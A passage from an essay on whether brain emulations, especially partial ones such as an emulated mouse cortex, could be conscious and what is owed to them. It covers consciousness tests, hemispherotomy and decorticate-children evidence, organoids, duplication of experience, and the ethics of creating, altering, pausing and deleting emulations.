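| Theory-based indicators | Mixed: plenty of feedback and perhaps a workspace, but no body, goals or lasting learning | Each theory gives these features a different weight |
| Animal pain and learning tests | No result | The model can't move or learn |
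| Verbal report and the AI consciousness test | No result | Mice don't talk |
| Chip test | No result for this model | It tests a material, not a program |
| Nonperson predicate | "Not a person" | A mouse's cortex could be sentient without being a person |

A count of passes and failures isn't enough to conclude that the model probably isn't conscious. Bayne and colleagues recommend checking first whether a test applies to the system, because a failure is informative only if it does. A model with no legs will not limp, but neither will a paralysed patient who is in great pain.

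That leaves PCI and the indicators, and the team could make both more informative. It could push the model into a sleep-like state by making its neurons tire more easily, as in the 2023 simulation, and check whether PCI falls. It could also shuffle the model's connections. If the shuffled cortex scores as high as the accurate one, the score depends little on the mouse's wiring and is weak evidence of anything mouse-like. To look for a workspace, the team could stimulate one sensory area and see whether the signal dies out locally or spreads and persists.

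Even if all these experiments succeeded, people would still disagree about whether the model was conscious. A supporter of global workspace theory might consider it a candidate for consciousness, while someone who thinks that minds need bodies would not. A supporter of IIT would ignore the high PCI and ask about the computer's circuits. The tests also wouldn't show whether the model could feel pleasure or pain, which matters most to people who think that only sentience confers moral status. PCI cannot distinguish pleasure from pain or from a neutral experience, and the model lacks the hypothalamus and brainstem, where many of an animal's drives originate.

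### False alarms and misses

A test can raise a false alarm about a system that feels nothing, or it can miss one that suffers. Suppose the laboratory gives its model a 2% chance of being conscious before any test, and has a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the model passes, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 16\%$$

If a model fails the test, the chance that it is conscious falls to about 0.2%. Most passes would still be false alarms because unconscious models are so much more common. If the specificity were only 50%, which is easy to imagine after Phua's results, a pass would raise the chance to just 3.5%. Nobody knows the true figures for software, so a laboratory that reported "16%" would give a false impression of precision.

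Whether 16% is high enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. Precautions are worthwhile if

$$P \times \text{cost of a miss} > (1-P) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

At 16%, this holds if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.2%, a miss has to be more than about 440 times as bad. It could be, because a laboratory can copy software. If a miss with one copy is as bad as a false alarm, and each copy suffers separately, a miss in a painful experiment on a thousand copies would be a thousand times as bad.

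Bayne and colleagues note that some people will accept a less certain test, or favour sensitivity over specificity, because the moral stakes are so high. This is reasonable when a positive result calls for only a small change, such as removing a pain signal that an experiment doesn't need. It is less reasonable when the response is to abandon the model, because the laboratory might then test its epilepsy drugs on living mice, which are much more likely than the software to feel pain.

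## What is the status of a partial emulation?

The first emulations that raise serious worries will probably be incomplete, like the mouse cortex without a body, because laboratories will build and run parts of a brain long before they can build a whole one.

Strictly, a partial emulation lacks some brain regions, some biological processes, or both. An emulation can also fall short because its neurons are too simple, its wiring comes from averages rather than from one animal, or it runs for only a few seconds.

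| What is missing | What the emulation would probably lose | Nearest living case |
|---|---|---|
| A brain region | Anything from almost nothing to everything, depending on the region | People born without a cerebellum, or without most of the cortex |
| Plasticity | New memories, and any plan that takes more than a few moments | Severe amnesia |
| Neuromodulation | Mood and drive, and perhaps wakefulness | Deep sleep |
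| Detail inside neurons | Unknown | None, since no injury simplifies neurons in this way |
| One individual's wiring | That individual's memories and identity | None, since every living brain is somebody's |
| Time | Whatever takes longer than the run | A patient who wakes briefly during surgery |

### What the missing parts would take with them

The number of neurons missing from a partial emulation is a poor guide to whether it could be conscious. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the neurons in a human brain, yet people born without one are plainly conscious, though often clumsy and slow to speak. By contrast, damage to a small part of the brainstem can leave someone in a coma. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, warns against dismissing the cerebellum, because imaging studies link its activity to consciousness and stimulating any part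 of the brain may alter experience. But a region can affect what someone experiences without being necessary for consciousness.

Memory also seems to be dispensable. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events afterward, but he could hold a conversation, and nobody doubted that he was conscious. An emulation with frozen synapses would lack more than Molaison did, because his remaining synapses still changed and he could learn new movements. His case therefore doesn't show that a mind can do without plasticity altogether.

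The sense of self may also survive more damage than theorists expect. One theory places it in the insula, a fold of cortex that tracks the state of the body. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes a patient who had lost the insula on both sides to a brain infection. The patient reported having a sense of self and, when an interviewer suggested that the patient's mind was somebody else's, asked when the brain transplant had happened. This is only one patient, and the rest of the cortex was still there, but the case suggests that builders could not prevent an emulation from having a sense of self just by omitting the region that a theory associates with it.

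An emulation with generic wiring would have no particular animal's memories. That matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to survive as an upload, but much less to whether the emulation can suffer, since a mouse can feel pain without being a copy of another mouse. The more serious doubt is whether generic wiring works at all, because an average of many working brains might not work as a brain itself.

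Three simulated seconds is too short a time to make plans, but a person can feel a burn in that time. A team that restarts a three-second experiment 10,000 times has simulated more than eight hours in total, none of which the emulation would remember.

Builders might also fill a gap with a recording, by playing back the spikes that the missing region produced in a living animal. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* describes a thought experiment in which scientists record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light, then play the same spikes back into the same neurons. When they cut all her synapses, her neurons fire exactly as before, because the playback controls them, but no neuron affects any other. If spikes alone produce experience, she still sees green, and she would even if somebody scattered her neurons around the room. A functionalist can avoid this conclusion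 by saying that the computation stopped when the neurons stopped responding to one another. If so, a region made of recordings would supply signals to the rest of an emulation but add no experience of its own.

### Cortex with nothing attached

The nearest living counterpart to an emulated cortex without a body is the half of the cortex that surgeons disconnect in a hemispherotomy, an operation for some children with severe epilepsy. The surgeon cuts the connections between the damaged half and the rest of the brain, but leaves the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. Seizures can no longer spread, and the child goes on thinking and talking with the other half. The disconnected half is alive, but it controls no muscles and receives almost nothing from the senses, apart from smell in some patients.

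Bayne, Seth and Massimini ask in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) whether tissue like this could be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that the senses do not shape and that behaviour cannot express. Patients with the most severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, can come close to this. Total paralysis and a severe loss of sensation can make them look brain-dead. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious at the time. But these patients still had whole brains, including the brainstem.

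Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded the disconnected cortex itself in ten awake children. Surgeons had isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The team used 19 scalp electrodes and compared recordings from up to a year before surgery with recordings from 7 to 35 months afterwards. They measured how the strength of the signal, *P*, changes with its frequency, *f*:

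$$P(f) \propto f^{\beta}$$

The exponent β is negative, and it becomes more negative as slow waves dominate, which happens in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. After surgery it fell in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The team compared the values with those of 44 healthy children, awake and napping. Nine of the ten lay outside the range for wakefulness, and the average was between stages two and three, the deeper stages of non-REM sleep. The connected half of each child's brain looked awake.

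Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. They give good reasons for caution. Between 12% and 45% of people woken from non-REM sleep report a dream, depending on the study. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while fully awake. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region that is behaving differently from its surroundings.

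Brain scans seem at first to suggest the opposite. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when someone daydreams or remembers. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres were intact enough to analyse. As a group, these still showed the network, though the usual opposition between its activity and that of other regions was weaker. In an earlier study of two children, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) used a classifier that matched the isolated hemispheres to minimally conscious patients.

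The electrical recordings are the better evidence here. Networks of this kind can persist in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so finding one is weak evidence of consciousness. Bauer and colleagues call the network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Both teams suggest measuring perturbational complexity next, although stimulating a brain prone to epilepsy carries risks.

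None of this is much reassurance about a simulated cortex. The isolated hemispheres probably fall into slow waves because they have lost the input from the thalamus and brainstem that normally keeps cortex awake. In animals, even a 30 by 20 mm piece of cortex produces about one slow wave a second when experimenters isolate it. Modellers can replace the missing input with a program, and they usually want to, because a model in a sleep-like state is no use for studying vision.

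Whether artificial input could replace input from the brainstem depends on what the brainstem's input does. It may only cause consciousness, as lightning causes a forest fire in Bayne and colleagues' comparison. A cigarette can also start the fire, and in the same way some other stimulation could replace the brainstem's. Alternatively, activity below the cortex may be part of what consciousness consists of. A cortex model with artificial input could be conscious in the first case but not in the second, even if its neurons fired identically in both.

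### Can there be feeling without a cortex?

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that the parts of the brain below the cortex can produce a basic kind of consciousness by themselves. In his account, the upper brainstem combines information about where things are, what the body could do and what the animal needs, so that the animal can quickly decide what to do next. Merker's example is breathing, which goes unnoticed until blood gases reach dangerous levels and cause a feeling of suffocation. This feeling seems to involve very little cognitive sophistication.

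Much of the evidence comes from animals. A casual observer might not notice anything wrong with a rat whose cortex has been removed. Such rats still groom, play, swim and defend themselves, and they do as well as normal rats on several learning tests. Females that lost their cortex at birth can raise pups.

Children with hydranencephaly are born without most of their cortex, usually because of a stroke in the womb. Doctors have often classified them as vegetative. According to Merker, Shewmon and colleagues examined four of these children for *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999) and judged all four conscious. In 2004 Merker spent a week with five families and filmed four hours of the children's behaviour. His account, quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, also draws on more than 26,000 emails between parents and carers. The children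 giggled, played with toys and responded emotionally to what went on around them.

The children are an imperfect test because some cortex usually survives. Merker replies that the remnants are often disconnected or damaged, and that most of the areas which theories of consciousness rely on are gone.

Critics mostly accept that the behaviour occurs but question what it means. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, distinguishes being awake from having experiences and considers the brainstem crucial only for being awake. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that nothing the children do seems to require reflection. That is probably true, but it is evidence only against sapience, not against sentience.

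The MIT philosopher Matthias Michel makes a stronger objection in Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*. People with blindsight, whose visual cortex is damaged, can respond to things they insist they do not see. A child without a cortex might likewise react to a toy and feel nothing. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms answers that researchers were misled by starting with vision, which can happen unconsciously, instead of feelings, which he thinks cannot. The comparison has another weakness. A person's report of seeing nothing comes from the parts of the brain that handle speech, so it doesn't rule out experience in other parts.

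Michel would change position if stimulating the regions below the cortex restored a sensation of pain lost to cortical damage. Focused ultrasound, a new technique, may soon let researchers try this. Neither side has a decisive result yet. Seth, who leans towards the cortex, told Scientific American that it wouldn't be very surprising if the other side were right about basic forms of consciousness.

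The two positions imply opposite rankings of which partial emulations are most likely to feel anything. If feeling needs a cortex, the leading candidate is something like the simulation of ten million cortical neurons on Fugaku. If Merker is right, a much smaller model of the brainstem and hypothalamus would be a better candidate. The existing fish model with about 3,000 brainstem neurons doesn't qualify, because it only tracks eye position and has no needs to balance. But a laboratory that left the cortex out of an emulation to make sure it felt nothing would run a real risk that it felt something anyway.

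### Brain tissue in a dish

Brain organoids, clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish, raise the same problem in living cells. They start as stem cells and organise themselves into structures like those of a developing brain. Researchers reported the first in 2013, according to *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*.

In 2018 the largest brain organoids were about 4 mm across, with two or three million cells. Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues wrote that year that consciousness in organoids was a highly remote possibility. Organoids have since become more like brains. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* cites work in which six-month-old organoids had electrical activity resembling that of fetuses in the middle or late stages of pregnancy. Lavazza (2021) writes in *‘Consciousnessoids’* that an organoid connected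 to a spinal cord can make a muscle contract.

An organoid and an emulated cortex are incomplete in nearly opposite ways. The organoid is alive, so it meets the condition Seth thinks software can never meet, but its wiring has developed without an outside world to adapt to. The emulation of an adult brain would have no living cells, but its wiring would reflect a lifetime of experience. Someone unsure whether life or organisation matters therefore has some reason to worry about both, and would learn little about one by studying the other.

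Measurements do not transfer easily either. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen point out that slices of cortex score about 0.2 on a version of the perturbational test, which would indicate unconsciousness in a patient. But the same score may mean something different in a slice, just as a temperature of 40°C is a sign of illness in a human and normal in a bird. Bayne, Seth and Massimini reply that scientists face the same difficulty with every animal, and that organoids are at least made of neurons, so there is no doubt about whether they are made of the right material. The second point does not apply to software, which has no biological neurons.

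*Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* draws the moral line at the start of consciousness, and mentions that brain tissue has no pain receptors. Receptors normally trigger pain, but a stroke in the thalamus can cause constant severe pain with no injury to the body, so tissue without receptors might still feel pain. The article also suggests that a conscious organoid might suffer from a lack of sensation. An emulated brain without a body might suffer in the same way.

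### A line, a slope or a blur

If neurons are added to a simulated mouse brain one at a time, from none to 70 million, and the finished brain is conscious, there are several ways it might have become so. Adding one particular neuron might have made it conscious, or consciousness might have increased gradually. There might also be a stretch in the middle where it is neither true nor false that the model is conscious, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

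The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends the last of these views. Unless everything is conscious or only humans are, some series of creatures or systems must run from nonconscious to conscious. The physical differences along such a series are mostly small and gradual, so a sudden leap into consciousness would be strange. Many people object that they cannot imagine a state halfway between experiencing something and experiencing nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that this is to be expected, because imagining what a state is like requires imagining that it is like something, and such a state is no longer a borderline case.

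Small changes sometimes have sudden effects, as when water freezes. In global workspace theory, the broadcast that makes information conscious also starts abruptly, whereas integrated information theory (IIT) predicts that consciousness comes in degrees. Even global workspace theory allows some borderline cases, since a modeller could shrink the workspace until nobody could say whether it still counted as one.

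The difference between these options matters in practice. If a hidden sharp line separates conscious systems from unconscious ones, a laboratory that gives its model a 10% chance of being conscious is uncertain about a fact, and better evidence might settle it. If consciousness comes in degrees, the laboratory may have a model that is definitely but only slightly conscious. If the model is a true borderline case, no experiment will give a yes or no answer, and people will have to decide how much protection it deserves.

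### Two copies, or one and a half

Suppose a laboratory runs the same painful experiment on two computers at once, and the runs are identical in every detail. Bostrom asks in *Quantity of experience* (2006) whether this produces two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so there would be nothing wrong with doing it. And if the universe is infinite, as it may be, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any new pain. He also argues that Unification would undermine measurement. Scientists trust a measurement because correct readings are more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences merged, each possible reading would be experienced exactly once,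 and scientists could not use its frequency to judge whether it was correct.

An opponent could say that the first argument only shows which answer people would prefer. Bostrom's most persuasive point is simpler: under Unification, a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later when it entered a state that some distant brain had already been in. It is very hard to believe that whether a brain produces experience depends on the past states of distant brains.

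If Duplication is right, a laboratory could not justify the thousandth identical run of a painful experiment by saying that it contained nothing new.

Bostrom then considers partial copies by imagining slicing every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and slipping insulation into the cut, so that one machine gradually becomes two. If the insulation goes in one component at a time, the first few cuts make no difference, because a logic gate is too simple to have an experience. A second experience begins only when a separated section is large enough that it would produce one if run alone.

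That rule is useful for partial emulations generally. If a team runs a whole-brain emulation and an extra copy of its pain pathways, the extra copy adds to the pain only if those pathways could produce pain without the rest of the brain.

The stranger case involves unreliable parts. Suppose each component gives the right output 99% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that every output is right is

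$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. On a lucky run, the machine goes through exactly the same states as a reliable one. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the program fully ran or that it didn't run at all, since the components could be slightly more or less reliable. He suggests that such a run might contain a fraction of an experience, say 0.3 of a pain. The pain would feel no milder, but there would be less of it, in the same way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

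This idea also weakens Chalmers's argument about Joe, the man with a half-silicon brain. Joe's experience could fade in quantity while every colour stayed as bright as before, so he would not be mistaken about anything. The fractions hardly matter for emulations on ordinary computers, because the hardware is so reliable. They might matter on noisier chips, but nobody has proposed a way to measure the fraction, so it would be hard to say how much.

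### Do partial emulations matter less?

The idea that half a brain has at most half the moral importance of a whole one has some merit. A being that can't remember yesterday's pain or dread tomorrow's has fewer ways to suffer. Cecconi and colleagues suggest that suffering may also require a sense that the experience is one's own, which a fragment of a brain might lack. And some people with brain damage have pain asymbolia, in which they recognise pain but do not mind it. An emulation that left out the relevant region could conceivably do the same.

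Leaving out the wrong part of a brain could make an emulation's pain worse. Brains contain circuits that dampen pain as well as circuits that produce it, and a model without neuropeptides has none of the body's natural opioids. It would also lack some of the chemicals that intensify pain, so nobody can say in advance whether it would feel more pain or less. Many people who lose an arm still feel pain where the arm used to be, and an emulation without a body might feel similar pain in every limb.

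Merker's breathing example suggests a more specific danger. An emulated brainstem might include the circuits that monitor blood gases, even though the model has no blood. The modellers would have to choose input values for those circuits, and if they chose badly, the emulation might spend every run in the state of a suffocating animal. If the experiment were about vision, they would have no particular reason to check.

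A lack of memory could also make pain either easier or harder to bear. An emulation without memory would not dwell on its pain, but it also could not get used to the pain or learn that it always stops. So we can't infer much about how bad an experience would be from the number of missing parts. But the more parts are missing, the less likely it is that there is any experience, and a laboratory could reasonably give a fragment less weight for that reason alone.

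The hardest case is a model that can feel but has no means of showing it. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* discusses a philosopher, Smith, who thinks that children with hydranencephaly come close to this. They respond differently to their carers and to strangers, and Smith concludes that they have experiences they cannot think about or report in the usual way. If that is right, doctors should give them pain relief during operations, as Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* points out, even though they cannot ask for it.

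Unlike the children, who can at least cry, a partial emulation might have no way to express pain. For example, a team testing painkillers might emulate an animal's pain pathways but omit the motor regions to save computing time. The emulation would be unable to flinch even though it still contained whatever causes an animal to flinch.

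## Is it wrong to create, alter, pause or delete such a system?

If an emulation can't show pain, the people who run it have to decide how to treat it without any signal from it. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 report on whole brain emulation, proposes the principle of assuming the most. Under this principle, they should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A mouse emulation, for example, should get the treatment that a decent laboratory gives a mouse.

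### Treating the copy like the animal

The problem occurred to Sandberg one evening when he switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he decided the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was treading on, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

Sandberg's main analogy is with pinching a laboratory rat's tail. The rat squeals and runs off, and the rules for animal research forbid doing this for no reason. Suppose the researcher then puts on virtual reality gloves and pinches the tail of an emulated rat. Sandberg argues that if the first act is cruel, "the same cruel impulse" is present in the second. This argument concerns the researcher's character, so it is a reason not to pinch the emulated rat even if it feels nothing. But it hardly applies to a researcher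 who has no cruel impulse and leaves a program running painful trials overnight. The objection to those trials has to rest on the chance that the emulation suffers.

Sandberg's rule holds only "absent countervailing evidence". Asked for an example of such evidence in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he described internal electrical activity that looked nothing like the real animal's. That exception would probably cover Shiu's fly model, since almost all of its neurons are silent at any moment.

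The principle might still assume too little. Sandberg suggests that software might experience something worse than suffering, and an emulated mouse without natural opioids might feel more pain than a living one. Treating emulations like the animals they copy can also repeat the failings of animal protection. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that the main American animal welfare law does not cover rats and mice, the animals that researchers use most. British law is stricter and requires a licence and an assessment of harms and benefits for every project that experiments on living vertebrates, according to Bostrom (2018) in *The Interests of Digital Minds*. So the principle works better as a claim about what people owe a mouse than about what the law requires.

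Bostrom thinks research on some digital minds should perhaps follow something like the "three Rs" of animal research: replacement, reduction and refinement. For a mouse emulation, these could mean using a simpler model when one is enough, running the emulation fewer times, and removing any pain that isn't necessary for the experiment.

Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones, because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. But the programmer would first have to know which signals those are, and blocking them might not relieve fear, breathlessness or the monotony of a virtual cage. A team studying chronic pain can't leave the pain signals out. In a talk summarised as *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015), he suggests that an experiment too painful to do on an animal may also be too painful to do on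 its emulation.

Early emulations will probably also be flawed. By analogy with animals, deleting a badly damaged mouse emulation seems fairly clearly acceptable, since laboratories already kill suffering mice painlessly. Human emulations are a much harder case. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg argues that it is wrong to pull the plug on an emulation if it would be wrong to do so to a person in the same condition. Laboratories could end up with many emulated "patients" who are expensive to run and have no realistic hope of a cure.

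The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks this is a reason not to start. In a passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he compares creating the first conscious machines to engineering infants with cognitive and emotional deficits in order to study them, which no ethics committee would approve. The comparison seems fair for a team that expects its first human emulations to be both conscious and impaired, but less fair for one that has checked and has good reason to think its model feels nothing.

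### Creating

*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom, 2001) proposes several principles for anyone who makes a mind, three of which apply directly to minds made by accident.

It is generally wrong to create a person whose life the creator expects not to be worth living. Bostrom writes about persons, but it would be odd if the principle did not extend in some form to mice. If it does, it is surprisingly demanding for short emulation runs. A laboratory mouse that goes through a painful minute also has months of eating, sleeping and nesting, but if an emulation runs for only one minute and that minute is painful, its whole life is bad.

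A being's moral status does not depend on how it came to exist. Bostrom's example is a deliberately designed being, but the principle must apply equally to one created by accident, just as an unplanned child matters as much as a planned one. A laboratory therefore can't claim that an emulation matters less because nobody meant to create it.

Bostrom distinguishes beings that will exist from those that never will. Nobody is wronged by not being created, but people have a moral reason not to start something now that will hurt someone created later. For example, a researcher has a moral reason not to write a script that will start a painful experiment at midnight, even though the subject doesn't exist yet.

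A laboratory might reply that it has done the emulation a favour, because the emulation would not otherwise exist. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider this reply using an imaginary human emulation called Emma. A company, OpenMind, builds Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma's early versions are incoherent, later ones resemble someone dreaming or psychotic, and the company needs millions of simulated years of trial and error to produce a stable mind. OpenMind then tests and modifies that mind until it is safe to sell.

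OpenMind could try to make up for this by giving Emma great pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that it would, since most people buy cheap meat from animals that were not given pleasant lives. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that helping a colleague get a pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose later. Their most important reply for emulation research is that pleasure given to one being can't compensate another, so a wonderful life for the finished Emma would do nothing for the thousands of confused versions that OpenMind discarded while developing her.

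### Being at somebody's mercy

Even if a laboratory solved all these problems and could create an emulation that wouldn't suffer by mistake, Chomanski thinks the emulation's extreme vulnerability would still be a concern. Chomanski starts from a definition on which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to withhold it. A small child is in roughly this position. A human emulation with an adult's mind might be in it for its entire existence, because whoever controls the computer can erase the emulation, edit it or change its world.

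An emulation can't agree to its vulnerable position before it exists. Adults are also vulnerable when they fall in love or board a plane, but they choose to be, and they can usually survive without any particular friend or lover.

Chomanski tests whether this makes creation wrong by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. The child would have an indestructible implant that lets a man called Balthasar, who receives the offer, alter its personality or kill it at the press of a button. Accepting seems fine if everyone in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but is clearly wrong if everyone there enjoys cruelty. Chomanski concludes that vulnerability matters mainly because of how others can be expected to use their power. In the real world, where most people are neither perfectly just nor sadistic, whether creation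 is wrong depends on what restrains them.

Some political philosophers would disagree about the first world. In the republican tradition, which Chomanski also discusses, living under somebody's arbitrary power is bad even if that person is kind. This objection is plausible for an emulated adult who understands the situation, but it has less force for an emulated mouse, which presumably doesn't know that anyone could delete it.

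Chomanski suggests that human emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them. Emulated animals are also worse off because a mouse emulation can't earn, sign a contract or complain. If a laboratory made a mind by accident, even good motives wouldn't be enough. Chomanski mentions that Balthasar may be too ignorant to help the child effectively, and a laboratory that doesn't know it has made a mind would know even less.

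### Altering

Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind may wrong Emma. One is creating her, and four others concern what researchers do to a running mind.

| Possible wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma | What a research laboratory might do | Could it wrong an emulated mouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflicting suffering | Uses stress and fear to train away unwanted thoughts | Sets off seizures to test a drug | Yes, if the mouse can suffer |
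| Deception | Makes her believe she has escaped | Keeps an emulated person in a virtual world without telling them | Probably not, unless the deception distresses it |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs and goals it dislikes | Adjusts an emulated person until their choices suit the experiment | Doubtful, since a mouse has few convictions to lose |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities for reasons that don't benefit her | Freezes the synapses to save computing time | Perhaps, if its life becomes worse |

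The remaining five are wrongful destruction, surveillance, exploitation, confinement and disenfranchisement. Most of the ten, though not suffering, depend on Emma being a person with plans and opinions, so they are weak objections to research on mice.

Altering an emulation can also help it, for example by giving it virtual painkillers or stopping its seizures. For a human emulation, the obvious safeguard is to ask permission first. Asking afterwards is less useful, because an edit to someone's values may itself make them approve of it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping an earlier saved state of the emulation, showing it what the change has done, and letting it approve or veto the result. This seems a good safeguard against unwelcome edits, though the altered version might not want the change reversed.

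If a modeller changes one parameter in an emulated brain, the same individual presumably continues with a slightly different temperament. Changing a million parameters may instead amount to deleting that individual and creating another, even if the modeller calls it an adjustment.

Researchers who model diseases rarely discuss these questions. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024 preprint) describes a team that simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations. That is reasonable to say of a model that nobody has reason to think is sentient, but the danger is that people will keep saying it out of habit as the models improve.

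### Pausing and deleting

Death is usually bad for several reasons at once, but with software, one reason can apply without the others. Sandberg mentions that death may involve suffering and that it irreversibly ends someone's experience and identity. Many philosophers, following Thomas Nagel, add that it deprives the dead of the good things they would otherwise have had. It also leaves their plans unfinished.

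| Why death is bad | Pausing, then restarting | Deleting a copy that has a recent backup | Deleting every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying may hurt or frighten | No, if the stop is instant and without warning | The same | The same |
| Experience stops for good | No | For that copy only | Yes |
| Memories and character disappear | No | Only what has changed since the backup | Yes |
| Future goods are lost | Only those that couldn't wait | Few, if someone runs the backup | Yes, if there would have been any |
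| Plans go unfinished | They are delayed | Few, if someone runs the backup | Yes |

Pausing an emulation has almost none of the features that make death bad, provided somebody restarts it. Bostrom and Shulman compare an emulated human's survival to waking from a coma. A pause can still do harm, since a person who wakes after twenty years may find that their friends have aged or died. A mouse emulation in a virtual cage would not lose anything like that.

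Sandberg calls deleting a copy that has a backup a "partial death". How bad it is depends largely on how old the backup is. If the backup was made an hour ago, the emulation loses an hour of memories, like someone who can't recall the end of a party. Deleting a copy whose backup is ten years old erases ten years of friendships and changes of mind, which looks much more like killing.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that deleting an emulation might not be morally like killing a person, even if the emulation is conscious, because it could be backed up. The argument relies on the speculative conjecture that nobody can physically back up a living brain in this way. Even without the conjecture, destroying something replaceable is plausibly less serious than destroying something irreplaceable. But this does not justify deleting the last copy or causing pain. *Law without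 law* (2017) offers a more radical theory, which implies that starting a simulation does not bring an observer into existence and that stopping it does not kill one. That would settle the ethics of switching a simulation off, but not of causing pain in one, because the theory leaves open whether torturing a simulated observer makes anyone more likely to suffer.

Sandberg leaves open whether backups make it acceptable for an emulated person to volunteer for a lethal experiment. He notes that present views on self-experimentation would forbid it, but that such views have changed before. Although the restored backup would remember only volunteering, the copy in the experiment would still go through all of it.

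On the deprivation account, deleting a mouse emulation deprives the mouse of nothing if the team was never going to run it again. Awkwardly, the team makes that decision, so it could excuse any deletion by first deciding to abandon the project. For a human emulation such as Emma, the account may instead make deletion worse. Bradley and Saad point out that if she could have lived indefinitely, her death might deprive her of much more than an ordinary death does.

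A sensible compromise is to pause the system and store its state. Running a human emulation might cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, while keeping its saved state costs very little by comparison. Storage would therefore remove most of the expense that worries Sandberg about flawed human emulations. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the states of early AI systems, partly so that people can benefit them later. However, anyone can run a stolen file, and a stored emulation that nobody restarts will have no more experience than a deleted one.

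### Mind crime

Bostrom and Shulman use the term "mind crime" for cases where an AI creates conscious beings inside its own thinking and abuses them. Yudkowsky's AI, which predicts people by modelling them in too much detail, would commit it on an enormous scale. More broadly, the term covers harm to any mind inside a computation, even if nobody intends it. People who harm an animal can usually see that the animal is there, but a mind inside a computation may be harder to notice.

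Bostrom and Shulman use a digital actor to illustrate the difference between portraying a mind and containing one. A contented actor can play a grieving character, as human actors do. But if the actor prepares by building an inner model of the character so complete that the model itself grieves, then the model is suffering even though the actor is content. Similarly, a simulation that has learned from statistics when mice flinch is more like the ordinary actor, while an emulation that predicts flinching by reproducing a mouse's brain may contain a mouse's mind.

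In emulation research, mind crime would be most likely during tuning. A typical search program tries thousands of sets of parameters, runs each for a few seconds, scores the result and discards all but the best. Nobody watches the individual runs. Early candidates will mostly be silent or seizing, so they are unlikely to feel much. As the search approaches the right values, the rejected candidates become increasingly like a mouse. The laboratory might protect its finished emulation without considering the thousands of similar candidates it discarded.

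### Ten thousand runs of one minute

Suppose a team runs a painful one-minute experiment on a mouse emulation 10,000 times, restarting from the same saved state. If the emulation is sentient, the total is 10,000 minutes of pain, or about seven days. If the team gives the emulation a 1% chance of being sentient, the expected total is

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 1 \text{ minute} = 100 \text{ minutes}$$

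or about 1.7 hours.

The figure of 1.7 hours of pain is an average that is useful for comparing experiments, but it isn't one of the possible outcomes. The runs use the same model, so either all of them involve pain or none do. There is a 99% chance of no pain and a 1% chance of seven days of it. Someone who particularly wants to avoid the worst outcomes might therefore take more care than someone who considers only the average.

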